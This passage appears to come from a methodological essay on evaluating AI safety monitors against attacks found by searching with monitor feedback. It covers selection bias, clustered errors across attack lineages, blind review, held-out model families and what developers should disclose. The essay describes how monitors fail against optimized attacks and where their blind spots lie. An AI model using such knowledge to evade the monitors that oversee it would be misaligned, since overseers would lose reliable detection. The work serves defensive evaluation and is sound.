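Luck in the source monitor's readings makes the diagonal rates too low. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar bias in Recht and colleagues' new version of ImageNet, on which image classifiers lost 11.7 points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of people who agreed with an image's label, measured with about ten people per image. Agreement was 73% for the new images and 71% for the old. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 people per image, agreement was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old, so some of the new images had matched only by luck. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

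Evaluators should likewise score the finished attacks again, preferably several times, and discard the scores that guided the search. This removes the advantage attacks gained from lucky scores, but not the advantage they gained from the source monitor's consistent blind spots. Evaluators should also keep attacks that do badly on the fresh scores, since dropping them would select on noisy scores a second time.

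Fresh scores also can't show whether an attack is still harmful, so people have to read the transcripts, without knowing which monitor was the source or what scores the monitors gave. They should read the attacks that monitors flagged as well as those they missed. Suppose a monitor flags 120 of 200 attacks and the reviewers reject 20% of whatever they read. If they read everything, 96 of the 160 remaining attacks are flagged, and the rate stays at 60%. If they read only the misses, the rate rises to 120 out of 184, or 65%, even though they would have rejected the same share of the flagged attacks.

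The reviewers also need testing. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three language models to validate questions, and two of the models approved between 92% and 99% of what they reviewed. In an earlier trial, a judge they used to verify answers caught every planted error. Evaluators could test their reviewers in the same way, by planting harmless transcripts among the attacks.

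Automatic filters do not replace reading the data. Huang and colleagues used a filter to remove 6,113 exam questions that depended on a missing figure. Another 2,180 were withdrawn after a later review of the remaining questions, most for the same reason.

Blind checks remove the advantage a monitor gets from flagging harmless transcripts, and they stop evaluators from mistaking correct low scores for shared weaknesses. But the valid attacks that remain are still those that were hardest for the source monitor to detect.

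### Holding out model families

Excluding attacks optimized against the monitor being tested does little good if the test still includes attacks optimized against closely related monitors. Evaluators can exclude attacks optimized against any monitor in the same family, meaning all monitors that run on the same language model or on models developed from it. In the worked table, A and B are then scored only on attacks optimized against C, and C only on attacks optimized against A and B. The rates for A, B and C are 70%, 72% and 81%, so C's lead falls from more than 20 points to about 10.

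This removes the unequal treatment of relatives, but C now faces different attacks than A and B do. If the attacks built on C are easier to catch, A and B will score better for that reason. Family names are also an imperfect guide to shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading commercial models from different companies, 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google, and only 0.07 between the leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones.

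An evaluator looking for an unrelated source model may therefore do better with a smaller model than with a rival company's best one. But Phang and colleagues found that weaker source models tend to produce easier tests.

Huang and colleagues used questions about everyday life in Taiwan to test the effect of leaving a model out of question selection. They dropped the questions that all seven models in a pool answered correctly, which reduced the set from 2,665 to 1,696. They then repeated the selection with six models and scored the one left out. Most middling models came within 3 points of the average of the other six, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection introduced almost no bias.

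That comparison hides part of the effect, because a weak model should score below the average. Llama-3.3-70B answered 66.2% of the original questions correctly, while the other six models averaged about 74%. When the other six selected the questions, it trailed them by only 1.8 points. A better test compares a model's own score with and without it among the selectors. Including Llama adds 191 questions that only Llama got wrong, and its score falls from 52.9% to about 47%. Including Mistral-Large, the strongest model, adds 17 questions and lowers its score by less than a point.

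These effects are much smaller than in the tests that Phang and colleagues filtered with a single model. The seven-model filter was mild, since it kept any question that at least one model got wrong. Spreading the selection over many models and selecting less strongly both seem to reduce the effect, though the weakest model still scores 6 points lower when it is included in the filter.

### Attacks that share an ancestor

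A search often finds a few disguises that work and adapts them to other tasks. The 200 finished attacks might be adapted from only 10 originals, with 20 based on each. Attacks based on the same original share most of what makes them hard to detect, so a monitor that catches one will probably catch many of the others. The twentieth such attack therefore adds much less information than the first.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests with related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, the clustered error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. The calculation compares each cluster's total with what the overall average would predict. Here are invented results for 10 lineages of 20 attacks:

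flagged attacks per lineage = 20, 19, 18, 16, 14, 12, 9, 6, 4, 2.

The total is 120, so the detection rate is 60%. If the attacks were independent, the standard error would be 0.035 and the 95% interval would run from 53% to 67%. With clustering, the expected number in each lineage is 12, and the squared differences from 12 add up to 378. The standard error is

√( (10/9) × 378 ) / 200 = 0.102.

The factor 10/9 corrects for the small number of clusters. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, call for at least this correction and a larger multiplier from the t distribution, 2.26 for 10 clusters instead of 1.96. The interval then runs from 37% to 83%. The 200 attacks are about as informative as 23 independent ones.

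Even this interval may be too narrow. Cameron and Miller consider anything below 20 to 50 clusters "few", depending on the data. In two sets of simulations with 10 clusters and the usual multiplier of 1.96, tests gave false alarms 8% and 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Lineages of unequal size make this worse. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 10 lineages are far below that.

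Adding attacks to the same lineages hardly helps. Cameron and Miller give a formula for how much clustering inflates the variance, which for equal clusters and a simple average is

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the cluster size and ρ is now the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. In the example, ρ is about 0.4 and the inflation is about 8.6. With 200 attacks in each of the 10 lineages, the evaluators would have 2,000 attacks but still only about 25 independent ones. With 200 attacks from 100 lineages of two, they would have about 143.

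Repeating the search independently, with new starting attacks and random seeds, produces new lineages. Using different people, or a different language model to write the candidates, would make the repeats more independent. Joint policy correlation relies on separate runs for the same reason. Repeats reduce the influence of one lucky or unlucky search and show how much results vary between searches. They don't remove the selection effect, because every run exploits the same source monitor's blind spots.

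Clustering affects comparisons less than it affects the rates themselves, provided that both monitors score the same attacks. Let a second monitor flag 110 of the 200, with between one more and three fewer than the first in each lineage:

18, 19, 15, 17, 13, 10, 9, 5, 1, 3.

The uncertainty around the 5-point difference is about 33 points either way if the evaluators treat the two rates as separate estimates, but only about 5 points if they first take the difference within each lineage. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates both clustered and paired intervals. A narrow interval doesn't correct for one monitor being closer to the source.

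### Attacks written without feedback

Attacks that people or a language model wrote without any monitor's feedback give all the monitors a common test. They are free of the selection effect as long as nobody uses the monitors' scores to replace attacks. This set also gives the statistical model three more rates and only one more unknown, the set's difficulty, so evaluators can compare the monitors' strengths without assuming that similarity is symmetric.

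Such attacks tend to be easy, which can make it hard to tell the monitors apart. If A and B caught 90% of 200 of them and C caught 95%, an unpaired 95% interval for C's lead over A would run from about 0 to 10 points, even if the attacks were independent. The set also covers only the ideas its authors had. It is best used alongside the searched attacks, to check whether the monitors rank differently without the selection. A reversal would not by itself show that the ranking on the searched attacks was misleading, because a monitor can be good at catching easy attacks and bad at catching hard ones.

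### The cost of the full table

Most of the computation for a table with k monitors goes into the k searches, so measuring all k² detection rates, including those off the diagonal, adds little. With 1,000 candidates for each of 200 tasks, three searches need 600,000 scores. Having all three monitors score all 600 finished attacks five times adds 9,000, or 1.5%.

Searching for attacks against every monitor is a lot of work, and so is human review. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 600 attacks takes 100 hours. To save time, evaluators can have people check a random sample from each source and use it to estimate the share of harmless transcripts, although this won't identify all of them. Evaluators can also use a smaller search budget, as long as it is the same for every monitor.

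If a monitor is too slow or too closely guarded to search against, its diagonal entry, the detection rate on attacks optimized against it, will be missing. Its rates on the other monitors' attacks are only upper bounds on that missing rate, so it would be unfair to compare them with another monitor's diagonal entry. If evaluators can run only one search, the best source is a monitor outside the comparison that is about equally distant from all the monitors in it.

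### When no monitor is independent

A deeper objection is that modern language models learn from much the same data, so no held-out monitor is truly independent. The evidence largely supports the premise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. On one set of 1,000 pairs, their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

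k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models of this kind would never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the same pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each pair, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of independent voters.

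A pool of nine source monitors may therefore offer much less variety than nine independent monitors would. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing kinds of model helps. By the same formula, six leading commercial models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller open-weight models raised this to 3.8. These figures come from judging text and may differ for monitors under attack.

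But comparing monitors requires only that none be much closer to the sources than the others are, not that they be independent. A weakness that all the monitors share lowers all their scores, as it should, because any of them would have that weakness in deployment. The bias comes from weaknesses that only some of the monitors share with the source, and the table can reveal those.

The objection applies more strongly to the rates than to the ranking. The language model that writes the candidate attacks probably learned from similar data too. If there are attacks that it would not produce, with or without the monitors' feedback, every rate in the table could be too high, and comparing the monitors would not reveal this. Having people write attacks is one of the few ways to look for these missing attacks.

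## What to report with the score

In the worked table, monitor C caught 80% of the attacks built on A, 82% of those built on B and 40% of those built with its own feedback. It caught 95% of the attacks that people wrote without any feedback. Its developer could truthfully publish any of these figures as C's detection rate, so a reader who sees only one needs several other facts to interpret it.

### Facts that change how a rate reads

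Evaluators should report which monitor supplied the feedback and how closely it resembles the scored one. They should say whether the two share a language model, instructions or training examples, and whether they read the same parts of the transcript. If they have counted how often both monitors missed the same attack in a set chosen without feedback, they should report that count too, because knowing which companies made the monitors is an imperfect guide to whether they make the same errors.

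Readers also need to know how extensive the search for attacks was and what feedback it used. A score from 0 to 100 provides more information per attempt than a result showing only whether the monitor flagged the transcript, and a written explanation may help further. The rule for keeping attacks matters too, because keeping only those the source monitor missed sets that monitor's detection rate on them to about zero.

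A score from one search budget gives little idea of what a larger search would find. Suppose a monitor catches 85% of attacks when the search tries 10 candidates per task, 60% with 100 and 58% with 1,000. The rate has nearly levelled off, so 58% is a reasonable summary for that search method. If the third figure were 35%, the rate would still have been falling fast when the evaluators ran out of budget.

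Evaluators should report the false positive rate with every detection rate, since lowering the threshold raises both. They should also describe the harmless transcripts they used, because a monitor that flags 1% of routine editing work could flag far more of a security team's legitimate work.

Evaluators need to report how many attacks they removed, why, and whether the reviewers knew the monitors' scores. They should separately count the cases where a monitor failed to return a score. If a monitor flags 171 of 200 attacks, misses 19 and returns nothing for 10, its detection rate is 90% if the 10 are excluded, 85.5% if they count as misses and 90.5% if they count as flags. The right choice depends on what the developer does with an unscored transcript in deployment.

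Readers should also know whether anyone ran an adaptive attack on this version of the monitor, and how many versions the developer tried on the same attacks before choosing it. Athalye and colleagues point out that when designers modify a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack has to account for the new defence. Results for an earlier version of the monitor are therefore transfer results for the current version.

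### The rules in adversarial machine learning

Most of these items have a precedent in work on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist of errors that had spoiled earlier evaluations. The checklist starts with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one, because it would be unclear which experiments could contradict the claim.

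The checklist then calls for adaptive attacks on the complete defence, a description of every attack with its settings, and the accuracy on unaltered images. For a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, it also calls for a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects ordinary inputs. For a monitor, this curve would show the detection rate at every false positive rate, so readers with different budgets for human review could find the detection rate that applies to them.

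Several items test whether the attack works. Doubling the number of steps should not make it more successful, and an attack transferred from a similar model should succeed less often than a direct one. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. The equivalent for monitors is a search that is allowed to remove the harm from a transcript. It should get past the monitor about as often as harmless work does. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the search.

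Athalye and colleagues prefer to list what the attacker knows rather than use labels such as "white-box" (full access to the defence) and "black-box" (no access to its internals), which researchers define slightly differently. Their list covers the defence's design, trained weights, training method and data, any randomness, and whether the attacker can send queries and what those queries return. A list for monitors would also include the instructions, the threshold and the parts of the transcript the monitor reads.

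They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand steps. If fooling one classifier takes a second and fooling another takes ten, they don't consider the second more robust. This argument is convincing when the attacker can work in private on a copy, but less so for a monitored agent that can't see its score and risks discovery with every attempt, because the number of attempts is then part of the threat model. Reporting the rate at several search budgets covers both cases.

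Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it without thought would probably be counterproductive. Some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They also advise that if a defence was published with 99% accuracy and a later attack cut that to 80%, anyone comparing against it should use 80%. A developer who says that a new monitor beats an old one should likewise use the lowest valid rate known for each.

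### Counting the best attack on each task

Evaluators who run several attacks on each task, such as three search methods on five tasks, have to decide how to combine the results.

| Task | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | All three flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| 2 | Flagged | Missed | Flagged | No |
| 3 | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | No |
| 4 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
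| 5 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |

The monitor flags four out of five attacks from each method, so its detection rate is 80% both on average and against the most successful method. But it misses at least one attack on three of the five tasks, so an attacker who knew which method to use for each task would face a detection rate of only 40%.

Athalye and colleagues recommend the last figure. In symbols, let f be 1 if the monitor flags attack a on task t, and 0 if it misses. The recommended rate is

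average over tasks t of [ the smallest f(a, t) over all attacks a ],

instead of

the smallest, over all attacks a, of [ the average of f(a, t) over tasks t ].

The first can never be higher than the second. Carlini and colleagues add that it avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each of two defences does better against a different attack.

Readers need to know the number of attacks per task to interpret a rate counted this way. If a monitor has a 95% chance of flagging each attack, independently of the others, its rate is 95% when evaluators run one method per task but only 60% when they run ten, because it has to flag all ten attacks. Two monitors are comparable only if they faced equally many attacks of similar quality. Evaluators should also use fresh scores so that one lucky reading doesn't count as a miss.

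The lower figure also applies only if the attacker knows which attack will work. For an attacker who has one try and no way to rehearse, the rate is closer to the average of 80%. Evaluators can report both rates and say which attacker each describes.

### Lessons from fake fingerprints and masks

People who test fingerprint readers and face recognition have a similar problem, because attackers present fake fingers, masks and photographs to the sensor. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing detectors of such fakes, groups attacks into species, each made by a common method, such as fake fingerprints from one material and one recipe. It defines a miss rate for each species. The summary figure is the highest miss rate of any species within a given attack potential, meaning the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources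 and motivation.

An example in the standard shows why. Two systems face ten species of attack. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first is worse for security because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species. The standard's summary figure is a miss rate of 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

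For monitors, a species could be all the attacks that use one type of disguise, or all those from one source monitor and search method. Evaluators would have to fix the groups before seeing the scores, because regrouping afterwards can hide a weak spot or create one. Rates measured on small groups are also unreliable. If a monitor's true detection rate is 85% for each of ten species and evaluators test 20 attacks from each, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 72% by chance.

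ISO/IEC says that such rates generalize poorly. Fingerprint materials can be combined in tens of thousands of ways, so no test set can represent them all, and rates for one set may not hold for another. A more experienced tester may get a different rate with the same kind of fake, and another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the result. The same limits apply to searched attacks, where the search program and the people running it take the place of the tester.

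In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) applied the standard's measures to 82 face-spoofing detectors from 45 developers. For each of nine kinds of attack, they reported the miss rate at a 1% false positive rate and the false positive rate at a 1% miss rate. On one kind, used to avoid recognition, the best detector at a 1% false positive rate missed 62% of attacks. Another detector, set to miss 1% of attacks, flagged 19% of genuine images.

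Pooling the images would have hidden this weakness, because that kind of attack made up only about 3% of the attack images for the task. The description of each kind of attack also matters. For photographs held up to the camera, the lowest miss rate was 0.9% when the edge of the photograph and the attacker's hands were visible, and 6% when they were cropped out.

### Official guidance in 2026

Government guidance on evaluating AI has grown quickly, but most of it concerns what models can do. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, issued a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published its own guide. *Best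 Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators.

The network's guide doesn't cover adversarial testing of safeguards, the special problems of evaluating agents, or the interpretation of results. Testing a monitor on attacks found by search involves all three. But the guide has a rule that still applies, which is that evaluators who refine a test protocol over several rounds should document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. The rule is meant for things like prompts and scoring instructions, but a search for attacks is the same kind of process, and a log of it would answer most questions about search effort and discarded attacks.

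The other rule separates how evaluators grade a model's answers from how they obtain them. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Similarly, the false positive rate and the review of attacks should be the same for every monitor, but the attacks may differ if the aim is to find each monitor's weaknesses. Using one fixed set of attacks measures how each monitor handles those particular attacks, so evaluators should state which of the two they intended to measure.

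NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents in November, open for comment until December 18. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, so it could give evaluators a common vocabulary for threat models. For now, evaluators decide whether to report a source monitor, and having a common vocabulary wouldn't require them to.

### Grading claims by access

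*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades robustness claims by the conditions behind them. It surveys methods that protect images from unwanted AI processing, for example by altering a photograph so that face recognition fails, and grades each method on three criteria. The first is whether its designers built and tested it on the target system itself, on shared components, or only on substitutes. The second is the opposition it has survived, from a fixed system through routine changes such as compression to deliberate countermeasures. The third is the maturity of the evidence, from laboratory tests to outside systems to sustained use.

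They found that most protections had been tested mainly against opponents who adapted weakly or not at all, and that little evidence came from outside controlled benchmarks. Their grades let readers compare claims from five research communities that had used incompatible measures of success.

The same access grade can be strong or weak evidence about a monitor, depending on whether the attack succeeds. In the survey, succeeding without access to the target is the demanding test, since the person protecting an image rarely has access to the system that will process it. If an attacker beats a monitor they never saw, that is also strong evidence that the monitor is weak. But if the monitor catches the attack, it has passed only an easy test. A grade for a monitor's detection rate should therefore be higher when the attacker had more access.

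Results for different levels of attacker access are best reported separately. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) separates direct attacks from attacks transferred between models, using six models that detect changes in land use between two aerial or satellite images. The transferred attacks were considerably weaker, so an average of the two results would not have accurately described either attacker.

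### What developers disclose

Developers already publish several of these items, though unevenly. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is among the more informative examples. It compares two monitor versions and reports results for each type of transcript, the share of ordinary traffic each version flagged, and the identity of the source monitor.

Other parts of the comparison are harder to use. The two versions' detection rates are not given at the same false positive rate. "Medium-effort" describes the human attacks relative to other attacks, without giving a number of hours or attempts. Anthropic is clearer about feedback in its separate test of its training monitor, where it states when the monitor's reasoning was available.

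OpenAI's 2026 account of its internal monitoring names the kinds of test the company uses and the material its monitors read, including the chain of thought. It reports that the monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged, which is a 100% detection rate on those cases. That figure alone doesn't show the false positive rate, and a monitor that flagged every transcript would also reach 100%.

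Google's 2025 paper on prompt injection comes closest to the full list, although it is a research paper and not a safety document for a new model. It gives results for each detector and search method, separates attacks built without the detector from those built against it, and includes enough detail to compare query counts. Developers could report monitor evaluations in the same format without describing any attacks.

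### One sentence under three designs

Suppose a developer writes that "the monitor catches 95% of attacks". In each case below, the monitor flagged 190 of 200 attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but the evaluators obtained the attacks in a different way.

| Where the attacks came from | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| People wrote them without feedback | At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor flagged 95% of 200 attacks (95% interval: 91% to 97%) that people wrote without seeing any monitor's output. |
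| A search against another monitor | At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor flagged 95% of 200 attacks (88% to 98%) that a search selected from 1,000 candidates per task for low scores on another company's monitor. Nobody searched against this monitor, and its rate against such a search is probably lower. |
| A search against this monitor | At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor flagged 95% of 200 attacks (88% to 98%) that a search selected from 1,000 candidates per task for low scores on this monitor. A longer or better search might lower the rate. |

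The second and third intervals are wider because they assume 40 lineages of five related attacks, with a correlation of 0.4 within each lineage.

The third result is by far the strongest if the search was competent. Two signs of a competent search are that the detection rate levelled off as the budget grew and that transferred attacks did no better than direct ones. The first result is still useful as a check that the monitor works at all. None of the three supports the original sentence, because "attacks" with no qualification includes kinds that nobody tried.

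These versions are only slightly longer. For an image classifier, Athalye and colleagues offer a one-sentence example claim that states an accuracy, a limit on changes to the image and the attacker's level of access.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A developer may object that publishing all this would help attackers, and some details clearly would. In the standard's example, naming the tenth species would tell attackers what to use against the first system. Naming a source monitor whose attacks transfer well would give them a good stand-in to practice against. Published attacks can also end up in the training data of later models, including models the monitor will have to watch, which would make the attacks a poor test. The international network recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private for a similar reason.

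Reporting most of these items carries little risk of helping attackers. They gain almost nothing from knowing that the false positive rate was 1%, that the search tried 1,000 candidates per task, or that reviewers who hadn't seen the scores removed 3% of the attacks. The exact threshold would be more useful to them, but readers don't need it if they have the false positive rate.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that anything a defender does keep secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker should not be able to extract it by sending queries. A set of test attacks is easy to replace if the evaluators can rerun the search. The language model underneath the monitor is much harder to replace, so a safety argument that depends on keeping it secret is fragile.

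Ngan and colleagues show how a published report can respect both concerns. They had planned not to name any of the attacks in their test, to encourage developers to build detectors that work broadly instead of tuning them to particular attacks. After seeing the results, they named the kinds that several developers' detectors caught well. For the others, they published the miss rates under labels such as "PA Type 4", without a description. Readers could see how serious the weaknesses were without learning which attacks exploited them.

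Monitor evaluators could do the same, and give the names, the source monitor's identity and sample transcripts to regulators or outside evaluators in a restricted annex. But the public can't judge whether an unnamed attack is far-fetched or likely, and has to trust whoever reads the annex. The annex is therefore much more useful if its readers are allowed to publish their own conclusions, including that the public summary is misleading.

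### Caveats that nobody reads

A different objection is that people skip long lists of conditions and repeat the headline number without them, as happened with the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Another page of caveats in a monitor evaluation would probably not prevent this.

A short standard label might work better because it would always put the conditions in the same place, beside the number. Official interest in standard formats includes the draft guidance and templates for public documentation of AI that NIST released in July 2026. A label for monitor C, with some details invented, could look like this.

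| Item | Monitor C |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, attacks built with its own feedback | 40% |
| Detection rate, attacks built with other monitors' feedback | 80% and 82%; both sources run on another company's language model |
| Detection rate, attacks written without feedback | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% of 10,000 harmless transcripts from internal coding work |
| Search | 1,000 candidates per task; the search saw scores but no explanations |
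| Checks | People read every attack without seeing scores and removed 3% |
| Version | The tested version is the deployed one; the developer tried four versions on these attacks |

The lowest rate comes first because developers have the most reason to leave it out. If nobody has run an adaptive attack, the first row should read "not tested" so that readers see the gap.

Developers could still fill in such a label without doing the work behind it. If it had only a yes-or-no box for "adaptive attack", they could tick yes after a feeble attempt, and all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had come with adaptive tests. Asking for the rate and the search budget makes a weak attempt easier to spot, though a large budget spent on a bad search would still look impressive. Readers may also be tempted to use the labels to rank monitors from different laboratories. Experience with biometric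 tests suggests they shouldn't, because a more skilled tester or a different search program could have produced a much lower rate for the same monitor.
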